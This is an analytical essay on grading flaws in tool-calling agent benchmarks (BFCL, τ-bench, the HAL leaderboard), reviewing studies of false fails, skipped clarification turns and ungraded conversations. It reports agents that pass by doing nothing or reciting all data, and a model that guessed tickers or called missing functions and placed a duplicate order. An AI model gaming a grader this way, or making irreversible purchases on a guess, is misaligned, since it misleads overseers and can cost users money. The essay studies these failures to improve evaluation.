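The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because the mismatched calls were not re-graded. A mismatch means only that the value was not on the list of accepted answers. "Miami, FL" would count as a mismatch, but so would the wrong city. Llama3.1-70B failed 7 of the original requests and 35 of the reworded ones. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatches, about 25 to 32 calls were affected, and it is unknown how many of them were correct. The 70% to 90% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of errors caused by the grader.

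Faulty rewordings probably explain only a small part of the drop. A random sample of 50 rewordings contained no faults, but the fault rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 12 requests in 200. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score fell least, lost 14 requests, and most of the other models lost 25 or more. Some rewordings may also have led the models to make real mistakes, as happens in other benchmarks.

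If grading errors caused the whole drop, and there were none on the original requests, the relative drop would equal *b*, the false-fail rate that the rewording introduced. That rate would be 7.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18.5% for Granite3.1-8B, a wide enough gap to reverse a ranking. The rates might differ because some models usually expand "FL" to "Florida", which matches the list, but the study did not test this.

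BFCL's developers wrote the lists for the original requests, on which these models scored between 0.905 and 0.975. False fails could have lowered each of those scores by at most 2.5 to 9.5 points, depending on the model, so this evidence doesn't show that BFCL's published single-turn scores were 14 points too low. The distortion is larger when a researcher changes the request, keeps the old list, and reads the lower score as a sign that models are fragile.

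### Extra tools cause a different kind of error

The third version of the tasks kept the original requests and added related tools. To create these tools, one language model wrote requests similar to the originals, and a second model wrote a function for each. For a question about the most points scored in one NBA game, the additions included a function for the most points in a career. A filter removed new functions that were too similar to the original ones. The average number of tools per task rose from 2.7 to 5.6.

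Accuracy fell again, but much less, and the errors were more varied. Some models picked the wrong function or made two calls instead of one, and some invented argument values. The stored lists still fitted the requests, so gaps in the lists are a less likely cause. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor treat these errors as genuine model failures.

Their own example is debatable, though. For "What is the ranking of Manchester United in Premier League?", a model with the larger set of tools requested the whole league table instead of the club's position. That is less direct, but the table contains the answer. The shares of each error type are also based on few cases, since Qwen2.5-72B got only two fewer tasks right than before. A few tasks that had originally failed passed after the extra tools were added, so some of the change in results is ordinary variation between runs.

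### Later evidence on BFCL's stored answers

An incomplete list can still cause false fails with the much stronger models that have replaced these nine from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues found apparent false fails with GPT-5.3-chat. They graded its answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL tasks twice, and it scored 84.13% with BFCL's checker and 86.73% with their own more tolerant one. Their checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected, and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted.

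The gain of 2.6 points is small compared with the drops in the rewording study, as expected when requests keep their original wording. But the 67 calls are about 18% of those BFCL had marked wrong. These figures count disagreements between two programs, and the second can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with unit tests, manual checks of random cases and an LLM judge.

They also looked at rejected calls from BFCL and four other datasets and found several recurring problems:

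- **Order.** A search for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" failed because the reference listed the keywords the other way round.
- **Default values.** A model left out a page number whose documented default was 0. The reference included `page=0`, so the call failed.
- **Spelling of dates.** "15 June" did not match "15th June".

BFCL's checker made much larger errors on the other datasets than on BFCL itself. On CONFETTI, a set of human-written conversations, GPT-5.3-chat scored 0.00% with BFCL's checker and 53.16% with the tolerant one. On Glaive, a much larger set, the scores were 43.99% and 88.46%. BFCL's checker doesn't support "object", a standard type for arguments that have parts of their own. When it encounters this type, it stops with an error and the call counts as wrong, even if it is identical to the reference.

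Two other studies are consistent with this but do not isolate the cause. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined three trained models on 200 BFCL tasks that need several calls. In 7% to 10% of the tasks, a model made the right number of calls but failed to match the reference, typically because of an argument value. These cases were not re-graded, so the values could be wrong, or they could be correct but written in a form the reference does not list. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), human experts disagreed with 40 of 200 BFCL verdicts, but the failures the paper describes in detail come from BFCL's multi-turn conversations.

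### Matching by meaning

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest replacing exact matching with a measure of similarity in meaning, and leave testing it on BFCL to future work. *CONFETTI* (2025) already used a version of such a measure. It compares calls as syntax trees, much as BFCL does, but scores text values with AlignScore, a model that estimates how well two passages agree. Numbers and other non-text values must still match exactly.

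Agarwal and colleagues use a more cautious checker. It first removes differences in case, spacing, punctuation and date format, much as the scorer in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* did for both the model's values and the stored ones. It computes a similarity score only if the strings still differ and the reference has more than one word, and it accepts scores of 0.85 or higher. Limiting this to multi-word references is sensible because a single word can reverse an action. In one of their examples, a correct stock order and a harmful one differ only in whether they say "Buy" or "Sell".

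Any such tolerance risks letting wrong values pass. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, uses GPT-4o to judge arguments and instructs it to accept "Vegas" for "Las Vegas" and any number within 5% of the reference. Accepting "Vegas" is harmless, but the numeric tolerance may not be. It would allow 19 rolls instead of 20 in BFCL's die question, which would raise the probability of exactly five sixes from about 0.13% to about 0.24%. Agarwal and colleagues also tried an LLM judge but abandoned it, partly because it often approved calls with subtly wrong values.

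A tolerant grader still looks worthwhile on the BFCL tasks in the rewording study. Llama3.1-70B failed only 7 of the 200 original requests, so wrongly passing all seven would have raised its score by 3.5 points, while incomplete lists of accepted answers may have lowered its score on the reworded requests by up to 14 points. But passing those seven failures would also have given Llama3.1-70B a perfect score, making the test useless for comparing strong models. On a harder benchmark with more failed calls, false passes could easily outweigh the false fails that the grader prevents.

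Similarity in meaning is also an imperfect criterion. Agarwal and colleagues treat "CHI" and "Chicago" as equally good values for a function that calculates sales tax. A person would understand both, but a real tax service might accept only one, and a checker can't test this without running the function. A clear description of the argument, such as one that requires the full name of the city, would establish which value is correct and make strict matching fair.

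Tolerance also doesn't help if the stored answer is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of CONFETTI's 506 reference answers. In one case, the user had asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference gave the checking account's number. They also edited 86 inputs, nearly all because the conversation mentioned a date without a year while the reference required a specific year.

Rewording experiments have a simpler fix. Whoever rewrites "Miami,Florida" as "Miami,FL" knows that models may now use the new spelling, and can add it to the list of accepted answers. Grading stays strict and repeatable, and most of the avoidable mismatches should disappear. The remaining ones need to be sorted by cause. *PluginEval* (2026), another test of function calling, divides argument errors into wrong times or dates, missing arguments and other incorrect values, and records failures of its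 LLM judge separately. However, its main score still counts those judge failures against the model, so readers have to check the breakdown to see how many there were.

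## A scripted conversation that gives no credit for asking: BFCL's multi-turn tests

BFCL's multi-turn tests include 400 conversations in which the model should at one point ask for something it lacks, but the grader never checks whether it does. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) scored seven models on the decision to ask. gpt-5.4 did best but came sixth on BFCL's official score for the same conversations.

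### How BFCL grades a conversation

The multi-turn part of BFCL has 800 conversations set in simulated services, such as a trading account. The user's messages are scripted, and the harness sends them in order whatever the model says. A turn can contain several tool calls and ends when the model replies without one. A reference trajectory lists the expected calls for each turn.

The grader runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. It then goes through the conversation turn by turn and applies three tests:

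1. If the reference contains a call on this turn, the model must have made at least one call too. Liu and Han call this the empty-turn rule.
2. Both copies of the services must be in the same state.
3. Every result that the reference calls returned must be among the results the model has received so far.

A single failed turn fails the whole conversation.

In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the same version of the grader and found that it does not penalise extra calls if the state ends up the same. When they penalised deletions, payments and similar actions that the user had not requested, the leader among 11 open models lost 14.5 points. Yet the grader failed a model for writing a tyre pressure as "32.0 PSI" when the reference had "32 PSI".

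The 800 conversations form four categories of 200, all based on the same scenarios. In two of them, base and long_context, the model has everything it needs. In the other two, BFCL's developers removed something it needs on one turn. In miss_param, the user's message lacks a value, such as the name of a stock, and in miss_func, the list of tools lacks a function.

The script supplies the missing item on the next turn. If the item is a function, the user's next message is empty, and the harness replaces it with a fixed announcement that the function is now available (*Critical-State RL*, 2026).

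### Why the grader skips the turn

Patil and colleagues say that on the incomplete turn the model should ask for what is missing or reply in words, without calling a tool. The reference for that turn is therefore an empty list. The empty-turn rule does not apply, because it covers only turns where the reference has a call, and there are no reference results to look for. The second test could still work, since the reference copy of the services has not changed, but the code skips it and moves on to the next turn.

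Any call the model makes on the skipped turn still takes effect, so a guess can help or hurt the model later by changing the state of the services. Asking a question doesn't change that state, so the model gets no credit for it.

A model that asks again on the next turn fails the conversation. Suppose the script has now named the stock, and the model asks the user to confirm the purchase before placing the order. The scripted user does not answer, so the turn ends without a call. The reference for that turn contains an order, so the conversation fails under the empty-turn rule.

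The same rule applies when nothing is missing. Kovalenko and Redchych found that in 322 of the 734 turns in the base category, the reference deletes something, sends a message, spends money or does something else that is hard to undo. The reference never asks for confirmation first, and a model that asks fails.

BFCL checked the incomplete turn for eight days in 2024. Huanzhi Mao, one of its developers, merged a change that switched the check on on October 31, and another that switched it off on November 8. The stated reason for switching it off was that the benchmark would now test "whether the model can perform correctly once the missing information is provided". In September 2026, Liu and Han found that the grader's code still imported the old check but never ran it.

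Dropping the check was defensible. By Mao's description, it looked for a turn with no output, so it would presumably fail a model that looked up the user's balance before asking which stock to buy. Such lookups are common. Qwen3.8-Max made one on 132 of the 149 incomplete turns on which it held back from acting. But the replacement tests whether a model can carry out a complete request, which the base category already covers.

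Kovalenko and Redchych say that 203 turns in these two categories reward a request for information. That is the benchmark's stated intention, but its code doesn't do this. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently confirms that the grader skips any turn with an empty reference.

### An order for an unnamed stock

In one miss_param conversation, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock. On the next turn, the script says that it is Apple, whose ticker symbol is AAPL. The reference then places the order, and goes on to look it up, cancel it and log out. Liu and Han followed ten models through this conversation, and these runs show how the verdicts arise:

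| Model | Turn with no stock named | Turn after the script names Apple | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | Asks which stock | Places the order | Pass |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Makes four lookups and declines to guess | Places the order | Pass |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Asks which stock | Only checks the price and the account | Fail |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Guesses AAPL and places the order | Makes no call | Fail |
| gpt-5.4, told not to ask | Tries to order "PROM", which the service rejects | Places the order | Pass |

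The first two models passed because they placed the order on the second turn, and they would have passed without asking anything on the first. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed the ticker, choosing the one that appears most often in BFCL's reference answers, so its account already matched the reference exactly. It had nothing left to do when the script named Apple, and it failed under the empty-turn rule. Under the three tests, an unnecessary lookup on that turn would apparently have been enough to pass.

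The invented ticker in the last row did no harm only because the simulated service rejected it. At a real broker, an agent that guessed a plausible ticker could buy the wrong shares, and it could not reverse the order.

### Scoring the decision with matched pairs

The benchmark already contains what is needed to score this decision. Each incomplete conversation has a counterpart in the base category, where the same request appears on the same turn with nothing missing. In the complete version, the model should act. In the incomplete version, it should hold back. Liu and Han average the two rates:

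decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back).

Acting means attempting a call that changes something the user asked to change, such as placing an order, moving a file or posting a message. Lookups and logins do not count, but an order that the service rejects does, because the model still tried to place it. A program identifies these attempts from the stored tool calls, without an LLM judge.

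A model that always acts gets 100% on the complete turns and 0% on the incomplete ones, which averages to 50%. A model that always asks gets the reverse scores and the same average. A model that acts at random with probability *p*, whether or not anything is missing, has an expected score of ½ × (*p* + 1 − *p*), which is also 50%. Only a model that can tell complete turns from incomplete ones can be expected to score higher.

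Some of the 400 incomplete conversations don't give a usable pair. Liu and Han removed 20 because of faulty reference answers, more than one empty turn or a missing counterpart, and 15 more because the two versions differed in other ways. In another 134, the reference answer for the turn in question contains only lookups or logins. A model that never acted would score 100% on those pairs, because not acting is correct in both versions.

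They then checked the remaining 231 pairs by hand, without looking at any model's output, and removed eight in which nothing necessary was missing, leaving 223. In two of the eight, the missing value was the user's own ID, although the user was already logged in.

### Results for seven models

The official scores below cover only the 223 incomplete conversations in these pairs. All figures are percentages.

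| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

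gpt-5.4 ranks first on the decision, at 80.7%, but sixth on the official score, at 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B, which leads the official ranking, is fifth on the decision. However, gpt-5.4's lead on the decision is small. Its result has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and it came first in only 77.8% of the random resamples that Liu and Han drew from their data. The table is better evidence that the official score does not track this decision than that gpt-5.4 is the best at it.

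The skipped turn also cannot be the main reason for gpt-5.4's low official score, because the model scored almost as low, at 39.1%, on the complete versions of these conversations. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.5% on the complete versions.

Later turns explain more of the failures. Across the seven models, 467 conversations failed even though the model had correctly held back on the incomplete turn. In half of these, the model's actions on a later turn differed from the reference. Another 28% had already failed before the incomplete turn. In 84 (18%), the model wrote text on a later turn without making a call. gpt-5.4 accounted for 40 of these, mostly repeating what it still needed or declining again.

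After correctly holding back, gpt-5.4 lost at most those 40 conversations to this behaviour. It passed 73 of the 223. If it had passed all 40 as well, its score would have been 113 out of 223, or 50.7%, level with gemma-4-31B-it and still eight points behind Qwen3.6-27B.

### One added line of instructions

Liu and Han next tested whether a short instruction could change the official score without improving the decision. They told gpt-5.4 to act as soon as it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. They told gemma-4-31B-it to do the opposite and ask about anything missing or ambiguous before changing anything. Neither instruction mentioned the scoring rules or a particular task.

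| | gpt-5.4, told not to ask | gemma-4-31B-it, told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when complete | 83.4% → 97.8% | 97.8% → 95.1% |
| Holds back when incomplete | 78.0% → 65.9% | 59.2% → 70.9% |
| Decision accuracy | 80.7% → 81.8% | 78.5% → 83.0% |
| Official score, missing value | +13.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Official score, missing function | +16.0 points | −5.0 points |
| Official score, base | +23.5 points | −6.5 points |
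| Official score, long_context | Not tested | −6.0 points |

The base score for gpt-5.4 comes from the 153 base conversations that had a counterpart in the pairs before the final hand check. The other official scores use all 200 conversations in a category.

The instruction made gpt-5.4 more likely to act whether or not anything was missing, so its better decisions when nothing was missing were nearly cancelled by worse ones when something was. Its decision accuracy rose by 1.1 points (95% interval −2.5 to +4.8), so it may not have changed, but its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. For gemma-4-31B-it, decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points (interval 1.8 to 7.1), but no official score rose by more than half a point. Its official scores on base and long_context fell by a statistically significant amount, and the fall on missing functions narrowly missed significance.

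To find out where gpt-5.4's gains came from, Liu and Han examined all 83 conversations with missing information that had failed without the instruction and passed with it. In about 55% of them, gpt-5.4 had originally asked its question and received the information, but then stopped making calls too early, on some later turn. With the instruction, it kept going. Another 24 conversations changed from pass to fail.

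In one of them, gpt-5.4 asked for a missing ticker both with and without the instruction, learned that the stock was Tesla, and handled the next two turns correctly. Over the three turns after that, the user asked it to buy Google shares, check the order and send a message. It did all three with the instruction but produced nothing without it. In most of the other changes, the model recovered partway through a task with several steps.

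A few cases involved a safety refusal. In one, the user pasted a plain-text password into a message, and gpt-5.4 at first declined to use it. The reference solution logs in with that password, so the model passed only when the instruction led it to comply.

Much of the rise is therefore a real improvement, since a grader should fail a turn in which a customer asks for Google shares and gets no response. But the experiment also shows that the official score can rise by more than 13 points in categories built around missing information, even when the model gets no better at recognising that something is missing. The same instruction forbade questions, forbade refusals and encouraged action, so Liu and Han cannot say which part raised the score.

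### Limits of the comparison

The models did not all start from the same prompt. BFCL supports the two Gemma models only through a text prompt, whose default version asks the model to point out missing parameters. The other five used their built-in function calling with no such prompt. The Gemma models therefore had a hint, yet neither held back as often as gpt-5.4. No model received both of the added instructions, so comparing the instructions also means comparing two models and two interfaces.

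Liu and Han ran each conversation only once per condition, so their margins of error reflect the choice of conversations but not the variation between repeated runs.

A larger worry is that gpt-5.4's official score differs between studies. Over all 800 conversations, it scored 34.0% in Liu and Han's study and 51.6% in Zhao and colleagues' study, a gap far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of conversations. Both studies used the model's built-in function calling. One possible cause is that Zhao and colleagues name a dated version of the model, whereas Liu and Han used a general name that can point to different versions over time. The model's sixth place on the official score may therefore reflect the configuration tested as much as the model itself.

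The matched-pair measure also leaves a good deal out:

- **What the model said.** Holding back includes asking, refusing and saying nothing. An LLM judge read the replies and found that 86.5% asked for the missing item or reported that the function was unavailable, while 5% carried on in words as if the work were done or the value known.
- **Whether the task got done.** A model that asks well and then bungles the order scores the same as one that completes it.
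- **Other ways to do the task.** If the function for moving files is missing, a model can copy the file and delete the original. The main measure counts that as a mistake. A more lenient version allows such routes, along with steps that did not depend on the missing item, and raises every model by about three to five points. gpt-5.4 stays first, at 83.6%.
- **Requests for permission.** On some complete turns, gpt-5.4 stated the cost of a purchase and asked for approval. The measure counts this as a failure to act, just as BFCL does.

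Weighting the two errors equally is also a choice. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, while a guessed purchase can lose money, so many companies would want to penalise the guess more heavily. That would favour gpt-5.4, whose lead comes entirely from guessing less often.

### Is the fault in the model or the grader?

Zhao and colleagues published their study a month earlier and focused mainly on the models. They sort a model's replies into tool calls, questions, refusals and requests for confirmation, and count the conversations in which the right kind of reply appears on at least one turn. When a value is missing, the right reply is a question. If a model passes more conversations than it asks questions in, it must have passed some without asking.

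xLAM-2-70b, a model specialised in tool calling, had the widest gap and the highest official score of the 26 models in the study, 77.5%. It passed 74.5% of the conversations with a missing value but asked a question in only 8.5%, so it passed at least 66% of them without asking. Zhao and colleagues say the grader hides this miscalibration, their term for a model choosing the wrong kind of action for the situation.

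Some of this behaviour is clearly a defect in the model. In one conversation, the function for placing orders was missing, but the smaller xLAM-2-8b called it anyway to buy Tesla shares. When the function became available again on the next turn, the model placed the order again, creating a duplicate. In the audit, two LLM raters examined 78 of the missing-function conversations and found calls to the missing function in 92.3% of them. The seven models in Liu and Han's study called the missing function in only five of the 343 cases where they acted on a turn with a missing function.

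Zhao and colleagues also show that guessing can lower a model's score indirectly. When a model made a suspect call on the incomplete turn, their software replaced it with a fixed statement that the model could not proceed yet. Across six models and both categories, this raised the official score in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 13.0 points, and gpt-5.4 gained 10.5 points on missing values. The test does not penalize a bad guess on the turn where it happens, but the guess often leaves the services in a state that causes a later turn to fail.

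The two measures can disagree about a single model. Counting a question on any turn credits a model that guesses first and asks later. Qwen3-8B asked a question in 84.0% of conversations, but the share fell to 66.0% when Zhao and colleagues counted only the incomplete turn. A model that asked on every turn would also get full marks in the missing-value category, but 50% on the matched pairs. However, the matched pairs cover seven models and no tool-calling specialists, which have the most striking gaps.

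Liu and Han blame what the grader rewards, and the code alone confirms this, because the grader skips the turn for every model. The models can still be at fault, as xLAM-2-8b's duplicate order shows. But a developer who tunes a model to raise its BFCL score gets no direct benefit from teaching it to ask, and the early-ending conversations give the developer a strong reason to teach it to keep acting. Neither study examined how the xLAM models were trained, so it is unknown whether this incentive produced their behaviour.

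### Separate scores and a user who answers

One remedy is to publish separate scores for the decision and the outcome, as *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does for methods that steer a model's behaviour. With Qwen3-8B, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations scored slightly higher than an ordinary prompt on the first decision to call a tool, ask or decline (42.00% against 40.50%), but clearly lower on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.50%). A single combined score could have hidden that difference.

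Kovalenko and Redchych instead changed how the simulated user responds. In their version of BFCL, a program detects when the model proposes an action that is hard to undo, then either answers yes or answers no and repeats the original request. Because the replies follow fixed rules, the test stays repeatable, which is harder when a language model plays the user.

The official score rose by up to four points for models that asked questions and did not rise for the rest. The gain came from questions that clarified the user's request, not from asking for permission. Of 712 conversations that required an action of this kind, no model completed more than six with confirmation for every such action. The scripted user's silence evidently lowered these models' scores little, because they hardly ever asked for permission. It would lower a more careful model's score more. In earlier work by the same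 two researchers, a model trained to confirm such actions lost about 1.5 points on BFCL's multi-turn tests.

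## Passing by doing nothing and failing by ending the conversation wrongly: τ-bench

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so the agent can get answers to its questions, unlike with BFCL's scripted user. The distortions come from the grading. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct outcome of those tasks is an unchanged database. The grader also runs only after a conversation formally ends, so a public leaderboard recorded about half of one harness's conversations as failures without grading them.

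### The reward rule

As in the lamp example, Yao and colleagues score each task by multiplying the results of a database check and a text check, each 0 or 1. A task's text check can require several strings or none.

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. She prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The reference trajectory is a single call that returns the bottle, and the agent's replies must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent fails the database check if it processes the exchange, and it fails the text check if it returns the bottle but mentions only one amount.

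The rule works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. To find tasks that broke this condition, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those it rarely or never solved. This is a sensible way to find correct runs that the grader fails, but it is much less likely to reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, because those have high success rates.

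### An agent that does nothing

The airline's policy forbids some of what customers ask for. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuses. The database should therefore end up unchanged, and the task has no required strings.

Now suppose the agent returns an empty reply without looking anything up. The database hasn't changed, so the database check is 1. The task has no required strings, so the text check is also 1. The agent gets the same reward as the one that read the booking and applied the policy.

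Zhu and colleagues measured how far this goes with two trivial agents, one that returns immediately and one that outputs all the data. The GPT-4o scores below come from Yao and colleagues:

| Agent | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary tool calls | about 35% | about 61% |

The agent that does nothing passes 19 of the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o. In the conference talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu makes the same comparison with o3-mini-high, a later reasoning model that also scored 35%. Doing nothing works poorly on the retail tasks because most customers want something the shop allows.

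The second agent exploits the text check by reciting everything. Some tasks need no change to the database but require an answer, which can be as short as "4", and the recited text will include it somewhere. The agent passes one more airline task and about four more retail tasks this way. Zhu and colleagues also object that the benchmark doesn't specify how it handles negation. Under the rule as Yao and colleagues describe it, "you will not get 54.04 back" and "you will get 54.04 back" both contain the required string.

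Listing answers could help a capable agent more than it helps the agent in the table, which never changes the database and so fails every task that needs a change. An agent that made the right change and then listed every price in the order could also pass text checks for amounts it had not identified.

#### Perfect reliability

Yao and colleagues also report a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent passed *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is

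C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The formula gives the share of those groups that contain only passes, and the benchmark averages it over all tasks. GPT-4o's retail score falls from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight.

The agent that does nothing behaves identically every time, so it has *c* = *n* on 19 airline tasks and *c* = 0 on the other 31. Its score is therefore 38% for every *k*. Raising *k* is meant to reveal unreliable agents, but it also makes this agent look better compared with any agent whose results vary.

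#### How much a working agent gains

Zhu and colleagues say the flaw inflates performance by 38%. That is right for an agent that does nothing, but too high for most working agents. They deserve some of their passes on these tasks, and they fail if they give in and cancel the ticket, because that changes the database. The tasks test whether an agent refrains from forbidden changes, but the rule gives the same reward to a refusal based on the policy, a crash before the first tool call, and a false promise that the refund is on its way.

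The benefit therefore depends on how an agent fails, so two equally poor agents can get very different scores. On tasks where nothing should change and no text is required, the false-pass rate *a* from the earlier formula is 1 for an agent that fails by not acting and 0 for one that fails by making forbidden changes.

A faulty parser can turn a working model into an agent that does nothing. When Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder on the retail tasks with a parser that lost every tool call, it still passed 7 of 115. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing scores 6.0%, which is also about 7 of 115. If the same tasks passed in both cases, the model's score with the wrong parser is no evidence of its ability. The rise from 7 to 10 after the repair could then understate the improvement, because a model that has started to change the database can fail tasks it previously passed by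 doing nothing.

### Conversations that were never graded

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton, publishes models' results and logs on nine benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe 21,730 runs on shared software meant to eliminate common implementation bugs, at a total cost of about $40,000. They also warn that scaffolds "can fail silently, leading to underestimated performance".

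HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks in two harnesses. Tool-Calling is specific to τ-bench, while the Generalist is HAL's general-purpose harness, which it also uses for fixing software and reproducing scientific papers. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed o3 at 54% with Tool-Calling and 20% with the Generalist, and o4-mini with high reasoning effort at 56% and 18%. These gaps could suggest that a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

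Of the 26 results on that page, 13 were below the 38% that an agent can get by doing nothing. An agent that makes wrong changes can fairly score below 38%, so these results don't prove that the grading was faulty. But a score of 10% or 18% was a good reason to look at the logs.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, did so and found that much of the gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench computes a reward only once a conversation has formally ended, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker.

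The Generalist runs its own loop to completion, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer's reply usually lacks the stop marker, and because no further step follows, the grader never compares the databases and the conversation gets a reward of zero. In the lamp example, an agent in this harness could return the lamp and correctly promise $38.50 on the gift card, but still fail because the customer's reply lacked the stop marker.

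The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded conversations stopped after a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so they had not run out of time. The grader ran when the Generalist gave up and transferred the customer to a human, but usually did not run when the agent finished the job and said so.

#### Grading the missing half

Liu took the agents' own tool calls from the logs, replayed them in the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's own reward function, so no model had to run again. The comparison covers the 41 tasks whose reference trajectory looks up or changes something in the database. In this table, the Tool-Calling scores are also re-graded, which moved them by at most 2.5 points:

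| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

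Over all its runs, the Generalist's accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.43. These pooled figures appear to include Claude Opus 4, which HAL did not run with Tool-Calling. For the nine models in the table, Tool-Calling's 13-point lead disappears, leaving the two tied. If we treat the benchmark's rule as correct, the missing grades gave the Generalist a false-fail rate *b* of about 0.30 (1 − 0.30/0.43), while Tool-Calling's was close to zero.

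The tie is an average, and the results differ by model. The Generalist trailed on eight of the nine models before the correction and still trails on seven, though usually by only one to three points. Its leads of about ten points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset its deficits with o3 and DeepSeek R1. Each Generalist score is based on 40 to 82 conversations, so even the 11-point gap for o3 could be due to chance. The direction of the correction is much more certain, since the Generalist's score rises for every model, by 7 to 20 points.

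The correction also affects comparisons between models. HAL's archive has 27 runs with these two harnesses, which form 351 pairs. Grading every conversation reverses the order of 48 of those pairs, about one in seven.

Replaying old tool calls could introduce errors, so Liu tested the method on conversations that HAL had graded. Rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 cases. Replaying only the agent's own calls reproduced the reward in 97% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were conversations that originally passed but failed in the replay, so its corrected score is probably slightly too low.

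The Generalist leaves after its closing message, and giving it an automatic zero for this fails even the conversations in which the customer needed nothing more. It arguably deserved to lose marks, because τ-bench is supposed to test conversation and a customer with another question gets no reply. But the replay already accounts for part of this. If the customer still needed a change to a booking, the database would not match the reference and the run would fail.

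The harnesses also have different step limits, and Tool-Calling includes the airline policy in the model's instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. The corrected scores therefore don't isolate the effect of being general-purpose, but they remove most of the evidence that this effect is large.

#### Where the extra passes come from

Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference trajectory only reads the database. Under the reward rule, an agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged and says any required text. Some of the newly graded conversations may therefore have passed for the same reason as the agent that does nothing.

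An agent that does nothing fails tasks that require a change, and on these tasks the Generalist's accuracy rises only from 0.28 to 0.33. The increase comes from 23 conversations in which the agent had solved the task by making the required change itself, but HAL had recorded a failure. Liu's per-model figures imply roughly 80 additional passes in total, so about 70% of them are on read-only tasks.

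The re-grading still compares the harnesses fairly, because Tool-Calling's conversations had already passed under the same lenient rule. It is weaker evidence of how good the Generalist is, since 0.43 includes an unknown number of undeserved passes. For tasks that require a change, Liu reports accuracy only for the Generalist, so the two harnesses may still differ on those tasks.

### Reference actions in the agents' logs

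HAL's logs also contained actions the agents never took. τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. To compute a reward, the grader resets the database and replays the reference trajectory through the function that executed the agent's actions, so the environment adds the reference actions to the same list. HAL stored that list as the agent's actions.

Liu compared the lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the log contained the complete reference solution, so a reader would think the agent had worked through the task perfectly.

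The extra actions also make the logs inconsistent with the scores. For tasks whose reference contains at least two lookups or changes, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the share rose to 92%.

Researchers rely on these logs. Kapoor and colleagues found through automated log analysis that a third harness, Few-Shot, included test tasks in its worked examples, and HAL removed the harness's results in December 2025. A researcher who counts tool calls in the airline logs, or trains a model on them, is partly using leaked test answers.

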